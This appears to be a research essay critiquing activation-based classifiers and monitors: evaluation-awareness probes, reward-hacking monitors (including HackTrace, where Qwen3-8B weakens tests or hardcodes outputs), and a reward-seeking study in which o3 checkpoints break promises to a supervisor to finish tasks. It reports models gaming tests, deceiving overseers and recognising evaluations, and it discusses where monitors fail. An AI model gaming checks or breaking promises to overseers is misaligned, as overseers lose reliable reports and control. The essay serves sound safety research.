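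### Test questions that look like test questions

Nobody seems to have separated the LLaMA-2 classifier's confounds from its labels. Researchers have done this for probes of evaluation awareness, which had also succeeded on several datasets.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe that generalized best came from 203 entries, each a question such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" followed by a yes or a no. It is the difference between the average activations on the yes answers and on the no answers.

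This probe had an AUC of 0.816 on a separate dataset of test prompts and prompts from ordinary use, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. Nguyen and colleagues had chosen the best of 80 layers by its score on this same dataset, so 0.816 is probably slightly too high. The probe also did well on several other sets of benchmark questions and user requests. The researchers concluded that it had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and wasn't simply exploiting spurious correlations.

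The training questions had the same format whichever answer followed, so the probe can't have learned format from its labels. But format is a confound in the test sets, because benchmark questions tend to be structured and user requests tend not to be. A direction that happened to respond to structured text would therefore do well on all of these datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues noticed signs of this. Prompts that the probe classified as tests often had more structure, and it misclassified some user requests that resembled mathematics problems. Their baselines rule out only two crude aspects of format, length and the number of special characters, and a multiple-choice question and a chatty message can match on both.

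In their main application, the probe classed 94.2% of prompts in a sandbagging dataset and all of those in an insider-trading dataset as tests. They took this as a sign that models may recognise safety evaluations as artificial. But the sandbagging prompts include multiple-choice questions, so the probe may have classed some of them as tests because of their layout.

### Crossing context with format

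The rewritten requests that misled Devbunova's probe were part of a larger experiment that varied a prompt's format independently of its context (whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use), giving four groups of prompts. The standard probe was trained only on the first and third groups in the table, where format and context always agree, while the paired probe was trained on all four.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Classed as a test by the standard probe | Classed as a test by the paired probe |
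|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests from ShareGPT | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the four groups weighted equally, the standard probe at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is right 51.1% of the time. A rule that used only format would be right exactly 50% of the time. The other layers gave similar results.

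Length can't explain the standard probe's success on its training groups. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the raw ShareGPT requests 113, so Devbunova divided the questions into 30 length ranges and drew as many requests as questions from each, leaving 1,076 prompts per group. Devbunova matched only these two groups; the rewritten requests were slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

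Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rewriting, so the probe might have reacted to machine-written text. Devbunova therefore had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the requests in a formal academic tone but without a benchmark layout. The standard probe classed almost none of these as tests, so tone and machine rewriting are both unlikely explanations.

DeepSeek-V3 had also added answers to some of the benchmark rewrites. Removing these raised the share classed as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the added answers had masked part of the effect of format.

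Paired training worked because both classes contained structured and casual prompts, so a probe could lower its loss only by using something other than format. Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of context.

The evidence for the paired probe is weaker than the evidence against the standard probe. Devbunova tested the paired probe on a held-out fifth of the same data. Both ordinary-use groups came from ShareGPT and neither test group did, so the probe could have learned to recognise the topics of ShareGPT requests. One test group consists of opening lines from MuTual dialogues, which aren't much of a test by themselves, and Devbunova describes this group as an approximation.

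Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from two new sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classed any of them as a test. Many such prompts are harmful requests that a real user could have sent, so the model may have had no way to recognise them as tests. Even so, the paired probe can't be a general detector of tests. Its training removed the link between format and label, but a prompt's source still predicted its label.

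Devbunova used one model and only linear probes, and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, have since probed six open-weight models from four families. In the best layer of each, the probe separated ordinary user requests from test prompts with an AUC above 0.7. But all the user requests came from one collection, WildChat, and all the test prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so in all six models the probe could have been detecting the source of the prompts rather than evaluation awareness.

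Heidari and colleagues also avoided confounding by prompt source in a test on 1,000 MASK prompts, which all share a source. They compared the probe's score with how clearly the model's output showed awareness of being tested. The absolute correlation stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model. In four of the six models, its peak was lower than the peak for a random direction.

This check is hard to pass, because at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no awareness of being tested, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Adding the probe's direction to the activations did make several models mention evaluation more often, so the direction has some connection to evaluation. But we can infer little from the AUC between sources about which prompts within a source a model recognises as tests.

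The LLaMA-2 experiment would benefit from the same kind of crossing, with gradient noise in place of format. One could train a sparse model on one random token from each of 200 texts per step, and a dense model on all 200 tokens of a single text. Both would use 200 tokens per step, but tokens from many texts usually give a better estimate of the average gradient, so the sparse model would now have the less noisy gradients. If the classifier then rated the sparse model as dense, it would be measuring gradient noise rather than sparsity.

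## Experiments that separate a property from its correlates

What a classifier can learn depends on what its labels record and which examples it must tell apart. Two studies from 2026 made these choices differently when training classifiers on a language model's activations to detect *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the task. A coding model might do this by deleting a test that its program fails. One study labelled the activations by the network they came from, and the other by what the network did.

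### Labels that record the training data

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned copies of three open-weight models (Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). They trained one copy of each on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weaknesses in how they are scored, and another on Stanford Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions with answers.

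They then recorded activations in the last four layers as the copies wrote their answers. A sparse autoencoder converted each set of activations into 8,000 features, few of them active at once. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression on these features to estimate the probability that the activations came from the reward-hacking copy. The monitor's score for an answer is the average of these probabilities over all tokens and layers, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as reward hacking. Both copies received the same test prompts, so the label couldn't be predicted from the prompt.

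Xu and Rivera labelled their LLaMA-2 activations in the same way, giving each activation the label of the network it came from, whatever the network was doing at the time. If the copy trained on reward hacks gave an honest answer, its activations were still labelled "hack".

Wilhelm and colleagues also fine-tuned copies on mixtures of the two datasets, with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacks, and did not train the monitor on them. The average score rose with the share of reward hacks in all three models, nearly steadily in Falcon and Llama but levelling off somewhat in Qwen. The researchers take this as evidence that the monitor generalises to unseen models.

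But a detector of fine-tuning data would show the same rise. If School of Reward Hacks leaves a trace of its topics and style in a network's activations, and the monitor measures the strength of that trace, then a copy trained on more of the dataset would get a higher score. The mixtures contain only the two datasets that define the labels, so the share of reward hacks always equals the share of School of Reward Hacks, and scores on these mixtures can't distinguish the two explanations.

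A copy of the model fine-tuned on honest answers to the School of Reward Hacks prompts could help distinguish a classifier that detects reward hacking from one that detects the dataset's topics. The topic detector would give this copy a high score, and the reward hacking detector would give it a low one.

### How strong the traces of fine-tuning are

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject commonly leaves traces in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the change that fine-tuning made to each model's activations on random text, translated this average change into related words, and added it to the activations to see what the model would write.

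To check that they weren't reading too much into the results, they had a GPT-5 agent use them to work out what each model had been trained on. With these results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 questions but no access to the activation differences did so for 39%.

The traces also affect what the models do. In three models, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that lies along the trace with the original model's values. All three then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted unrelated text better. This suggests that the trace is a kind of overfitting, since every fine-tuning example shares a subject and the model benefits from always having that subject active.

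This makes the data-detector explanation of the rising scores plausible, but one detail fits less well. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at a tenth of the amount of fine-tuning text. If the monitor were detecting such traces, we might expect its score to drop clearly between 100% and 90% reward hacks, but Wilhelm and colleagues describe the scores at 50% and 90% as already high. A classifier trained to find one particular difference may be more sensitive than an agent guessing from lists of words. Ordinary chat training also left little or no detectable trace, so the problem should be worst for classifiers trained on networks that were each trained on a single narrow dataset, such as the LLaMA-2 copies that Xu and Rivera trained on school mathematics.

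### What the comparison with judged answers adds

Wilhelm and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the finished answers and say which ones were reward hacking. They compared its judgments with the monitor's decisions using the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of flagged answers that GPT-4o also calls hacks, and recall is the share of GPT-4o's hacks that the monitor flags.

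| Share of reward hacks in the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

This is a better test than the rising scores because GPT-4o judges what an answer does and doesn't know which data the network trained on. However, each figure in the table comes from a single kind of fine-tuned model, and a monitor that only recognises the model could score just as well. Suppose the monitor flags every answer, and GPT-4o calls a share q of them hacks. Precision is then q and recall is 1, so

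$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

With q = 0.82, this gives 0.90, about the same as the figure for Falcon with 100% reward hacks. Wilhelm and colleagues don't report how many answers GPT-4o called hacks, so we can't tell how much better than this the monitor did.

The perfect scores in the top row are also hard to interpret. If GPT-4o found no hacks there and the monitor flagged none, precision and recall are both zero divided by zero. The 1.000 must then come from a convention for that case, or from counting "no hack" as the class to detect.

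The monitor's score changes over the course of an answer. When the models reasoned in writing first, the score tended to fall in Llama and rise in Qwen, so it isn't just a constant that identifies the network. But traces of the training dataset could also be stronger in some parts of an answer than in others. The missing test would compare answers from the same network and check whether the monitor gives higher scores to the ones that are reward hacking.

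### Labels that record what the model did

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, ran that test on a much larger scale. (This is Hao Jiang, not the Jiang of *The Value Axis*.) They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competitive programming problems. The model had up to three turns to write a program and respond to test results, and was told to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". In some attempts it could edit the test file, and in others the file was read-only.

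Every attempt came from the same weights, so a classifier can't lower its loss by recognising the network. GPT-5.4 examined the final files of most attempts, and Jiang and colleagues derived two labels from its verdicts. The attempt label is positive if the files contain a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a program that prints the expected outputs without computing them. The success label is positive only if the files contain a shortcut and the program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. An attempt whose shortcut doesn't work is therefore positive under the attempt label and negative under the success label.

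A monitor could still do well by identifying the problems on which the model often takes shortcuts. For example, the model might attempt a hard problem and an easy one 100 times each, taking shortcuts in 90 of the hard attempts and 10 of the easy ones. A monitor that outputs 1 for every hard attempt and 0 for every easy one can't distinguish between attempts at the same problem. Yet if we pick a shortcut and an honest attempt at random, the shortcut has the higher score 81% of the time and the two tie 18% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.90.

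Jiang and colleagues therefore compare attempts only within a problem. For each problem p that has both kinds of attempt, they take every pair of one positive and one negative attempt, and average over the set P of such problems:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac12 \Pr(s^+ = s^-)\right]_p$$

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the monitor's scores for the positive and negative attempts in a pair. The monitor in the example gets exactly 0.5 because all of its comparisons are ties. None of the 315 test problems occurred in training, and 239 of them had both a positive and a negative attempt.

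Training on successful exploits gave very poor results when the model could edit the tests. These are the within-problem AUCs for detecting attempted shortcuts:

| What the monitor uses | Trained on attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during writing, averaged over tokens | 0.962 | 0.303 |
| Activations during writing, the eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| Activations from rereading the finished files | 0.998 | 0.133 |
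| Activations after asking the model if it was truthful | 0.990 | 0.149 |
| 22 simple features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.246 |

An AUC of 0.133 means that the monitor scored the honest attempt higher in most pairs. The same monitors did well on the task they were trained for. Those that used activations detected successful exploits with AUCs of 0.882 to 0.987.

This is because only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the editable-test training data succeeded. Under the success label, the other 97% were negative examples, so the monitors learned to give most tampering a low score. When the test file was read-only, about 79% of shortcuts in the training data succeeded, and the choice of label mattered much less. Even on failed shortcuts, that choice changed the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 for some monitors and by less than 0.01 for others.

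The monitors trained on successes were also at a disadvantage because nearly all their positive examples came from read-only problems, where tampering with tests is impossible. Jiang and colleagues controlled for this by training only on editable-test attempts and cutting the attempt-labelled positives to the same 294 per training set, drawn from the same problems. The monitors trained on attempts still reached 0.94 and 0.99, compared with 0.44 and 0.18 for those trained on successes. The number and source of the examples can't explain the gap, so it must come from the labels.

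They also trained monitors to predict whether the visible tests would pass. These monitors ranked shortcuts below honest attempts too, with AUCs of 0.35 and 0.13. Jiang and colleagues conclude that passing alone doesn't explain the reversal. That seems narrowly right, because one of the monitors trained on successes had an AUC of only 0.16 even among attempts that all failed the tests. But the similar results suggest that these monitors at least partly learned what promising code looks like, which is different from cheating.

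The reversal was weaker in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the AUCs were 0.45 to 0.70 with success labels and 0.84 to 0.995 with attempt labels. The prompt's invitation to cheat also doesn't seem to matter much. Without the words "by any means necessary", Qwen3-8B still took shortcuts in 19.5% of editable-test attempts, and the monitors that used activations had AUCs of 0.96 or higher.

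These results don't show that the activations contain an intention to cheat, because the 22 simple features of the finished files do about as well as the activations, and checking only whether the model edited the test file gives an AUC of 0.92. The monitor may well be detecting that the model is editing the test file. That is good enough for catching shortcuts, but it would be a problem for a goal-directedness classifier, which is meant to detect something we can't learn from behaviour alone.

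### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The labels in HackTrace depend on a judge's opinion of the finished files, and Wilhelm and colleagues relied on a judge to check their monitor. A different approach is to set up a conflict and see which way the model goes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this for *reward-seeking*, which they define as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. (OpenAI's alignment blog carries a version under the title *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.)

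A model that tries to please its grader and one that does what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues separate them by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotes in Python code and the developer prefers single quotes. In the other copy's documents, it is the other way round. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model behaves. If R is the share of programs written with double quotes, the gap is

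$$R(\text{grader: double, developer: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, developer: double})$$

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The researchers use the same difference in log-odds to average over different features of code. This difference doesn't shrink just because a habit is already very common or very rare.

An earlier version of the experiment failed because it described the wishes of only one party at a time. When the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, the behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents were about. The models' written reasoning showed that they were inferring one party's wishes from the other's. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law requires a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Giving the two parties opposite wishes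 removes this confound.

The contrast should also remove most of the fine-tuning traces that Minder and colleagues found. Both copies train on documents about the same parties and the same features of code, so a general trace of those subjects should affect both about equally and largely cancel in the gap. This matters because 20 of Minder and colleagues' 33 models had trained on invented documents of this type, and Højmark and colleagues, who wanted the beliefs to be salient, left out the unrelated text that would have weakened the traces.

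To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party that the version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against the users. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which was the weakest of the three, and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

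They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, saved before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while gaps between other pairs of parties changed less. Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could then finish only by breaking that promise.

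| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the reverse | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The method also identified two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning until they cheated on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the reward-hacking version and 2 for the original.

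This is fairly strong evidence that the training changed how much these models care about their grader, though the evidence for growth over time comes from a single run. The documents about one party could be more convincing than those about another, but every checkpoint would have the same bias. A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model might not have recalled the documents during the task.

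A gap of this kind would be a good independent standard for classifiers that use activations. Researchers could measure it in a few dozen networks and check whether a classifier's ratings rise with it. The gap depends on behaviour under a controlled change of belief, so the classifier couldn't match it just by recognising a dataset or a training method. However, the gap doesn't measure goal-directedness in general, because a model devoted to its users would have a large gap in the opposite direction and might pursue its goal just as consistently.

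### A crossed test for goal-directedness classifiers

The taxi classifiers could go through an equally demanding test. Their main weakness is that the sparse and dense policies probably differed in several ways at once. Suppose that a classifier's rating, in log-odds, is

$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_S S + b_R R$$

where S is 1 for a policy trained on sparse rewards and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 for a policy that achieves a high return and 0 otherwise. (The return is the total reward that the policy collects.) If all the sparse policies have low returns and all the dense ones have high returns, the two classes differ by $b_S - b_R$, and we can't tell how much of this is due to sparsity. If half of each class has a high return, the difference is $b_S$.

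The same idea works for more variables. A *crossed* design includes every combination of their values, so that each variable is unrelated to all the others. For the taxi game, there are five variables to cross, with two levels each:

- Reward sparsity: rewards on 1% of states or on all of them.
- Training length: 5,000 or 20,000 episodes.
- Achieved return: about 70% or 95% of the way from a random policy's return to the best possible one.
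- Learning algorithm: Q-learning or a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and keeps no table of values.
- Staying put: only moving actions or only staying actions in the 96 states that never occur in play.

Calculating the achieved return requires knowing the best possible return for every reward function. Xu and Rivera describe exact solutions as intractable in this game, but a table of 500 states and six actions has only 3,000 entries, which a laptop can compute in seconds. To separate return from training length, an experimenter would adjust the learning rate until a run reaches the required return after the required number of episodes.

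Editing the 96 impossible states changes the share of states in which a policy stays put by up to 19 percentage points, without changing how the taxi drives. If the rating changes, the classifier depends on something that doesn't affect the taxi's behaviour. This test is cleaner than the original experiment, which changed staying actions throughout the table.

Copying the within-problem comparison from HackTrace would also help. Each sparse reward function could be made by reducing 99% of the rewards in a dense one to nearly zero. This would give pairs of policies whose largest rewards are partly in the same places. An AUC computed within pairs would show whether the classifier detects sparsity or just the location of the rewards.

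The simplest test is to run an existing classifier on all 32 combinations and see which variables change its rating. A harder test is to train a new classifier with one level of a variable held out, for instance by training it only on Q-learning policies and testing it only on policy-gradient ones. A random split wouldn't work, because it would put every combination in both the training and test sets. Within the training set, sparsity must still be unrelated to the other variables, as format was to context in Devbunova's paired training.

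The rival explanations make different predictions:

| What the classifier tracks | Sparse and dense policies that match on everything else | What moves the rating at fixed sparsity | Sparse and dense policies from a held-out algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sparsity | Different ratings | Nothing | Different ratings |
| Training length | Same rating | Number of episodes | Same rating |
| Achieved return | Same rating | Return | Same rating |
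| A by-product of Q-learning on sparse rewards | Different ratings under Q-learning only | Possibly the algorithm | Same rating |
| Staying put | Same rating | Edits to the impossible states | Same rating |

A real classifier will probably use a mixture of these, and the design would show how much each one contributes. With 50 training runs for each of the 16 combinations that need separate training, there would be 800 policies. If ratings have a standard deviation of σ within each combination, the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the design is

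$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{800}} \approx 0.07\sigma$$

so even a modest effect would be visible. It would still be necessary to repeat the analysis with classifiers trained on different batches of policies.

If only sparsity changes the rating, the classifier detects sparse rewards, but this doesn't show that sparse rewards make a policy goal-directed. Showing that requires a separate behavioural standard, as in the study of reward-seeking. For a taxi, one option is to take it off its route with a few random moves and record how often it still ends up in the same place. If the ratings predicted this recovery rate among policies with equally sparse rewards and similar returns, they would be much better evidence of goal-directedness.

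### Costs and an objection

At the speed of the original experiments, 800 runs of the taxi version would take a laptop about a day, plus extra time for the longer runs and the ones that miss their target return.

Matching can also create new confounds. Sparse rewards are harder to learn from, so a sparse-reward run may need a higher learning rate to reach the same return in the same number of episodes. The learning rate would then differ between the classes. The only remedy is to record such variables and check whether they predict the class on their own.

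For language models, the main expense is training many networks. Sixteen combinations with four networks each would require 64 fine-tuning runs, whereas Xu and Rivera trained one network per class. A half-size design with eight well-chosen combinations needs 32 runs and keeps every variable balanced, but it can't distinguish some joint effects of two variables from others. These numbers are realistic for a well-funded laboratory, since Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each of their four o3 checkpoints for the coding-style tests alone. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data would add expense but should weaken the traces of narrow subjects.

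The main objection is that some of these variables may be part of goal-directedness, in which case holding them fixed removes some of what we want to measure. Xu and Rivera name optimality, generality and sparsity as key elements of their definition. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also depends on optimality. When they raised an agent's probability of choosing a random action from 0.1 to 0.7, the agent's score for the best-fitting goal fell from 26.1 to 0.10. It would be strange to call optimality a confound here, since an agent that acts at random most of the time is barely pursuing a goal.

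Even so, return and goal-directedness don't always match in other cases. MacDermott and colleagues also scored optimal policies for goal regions of different sizes. The score, measured against the known goal, fell from 37.8 for a region one square long to 18.9 for a region four squares long. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies would succeed. The failed shortcuts in HackTrace were still attempts to cheat, so a low return doesn't prove that an agent wasn't trying.

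The crossed design estimates the effect of each variable separately, so we don't have to decide in advance whether return is part of goal-directedness. Anyone who thinks it is can count the effect of return as a success of the classifier, but not as evidence that the classifier detects something beyond performance.

But the design can't be fully applied to the comparison between reward-maximising and random policies. A policy that picks random actions will practically never achieve 95% of the best return in the taxi game, so half of the combinations would be empty. The two classes differ in performance by definition, so the most we can do is add policies that perform well for other reasons, such as lookup tables copied from a planner, and see how the classifier rates them.
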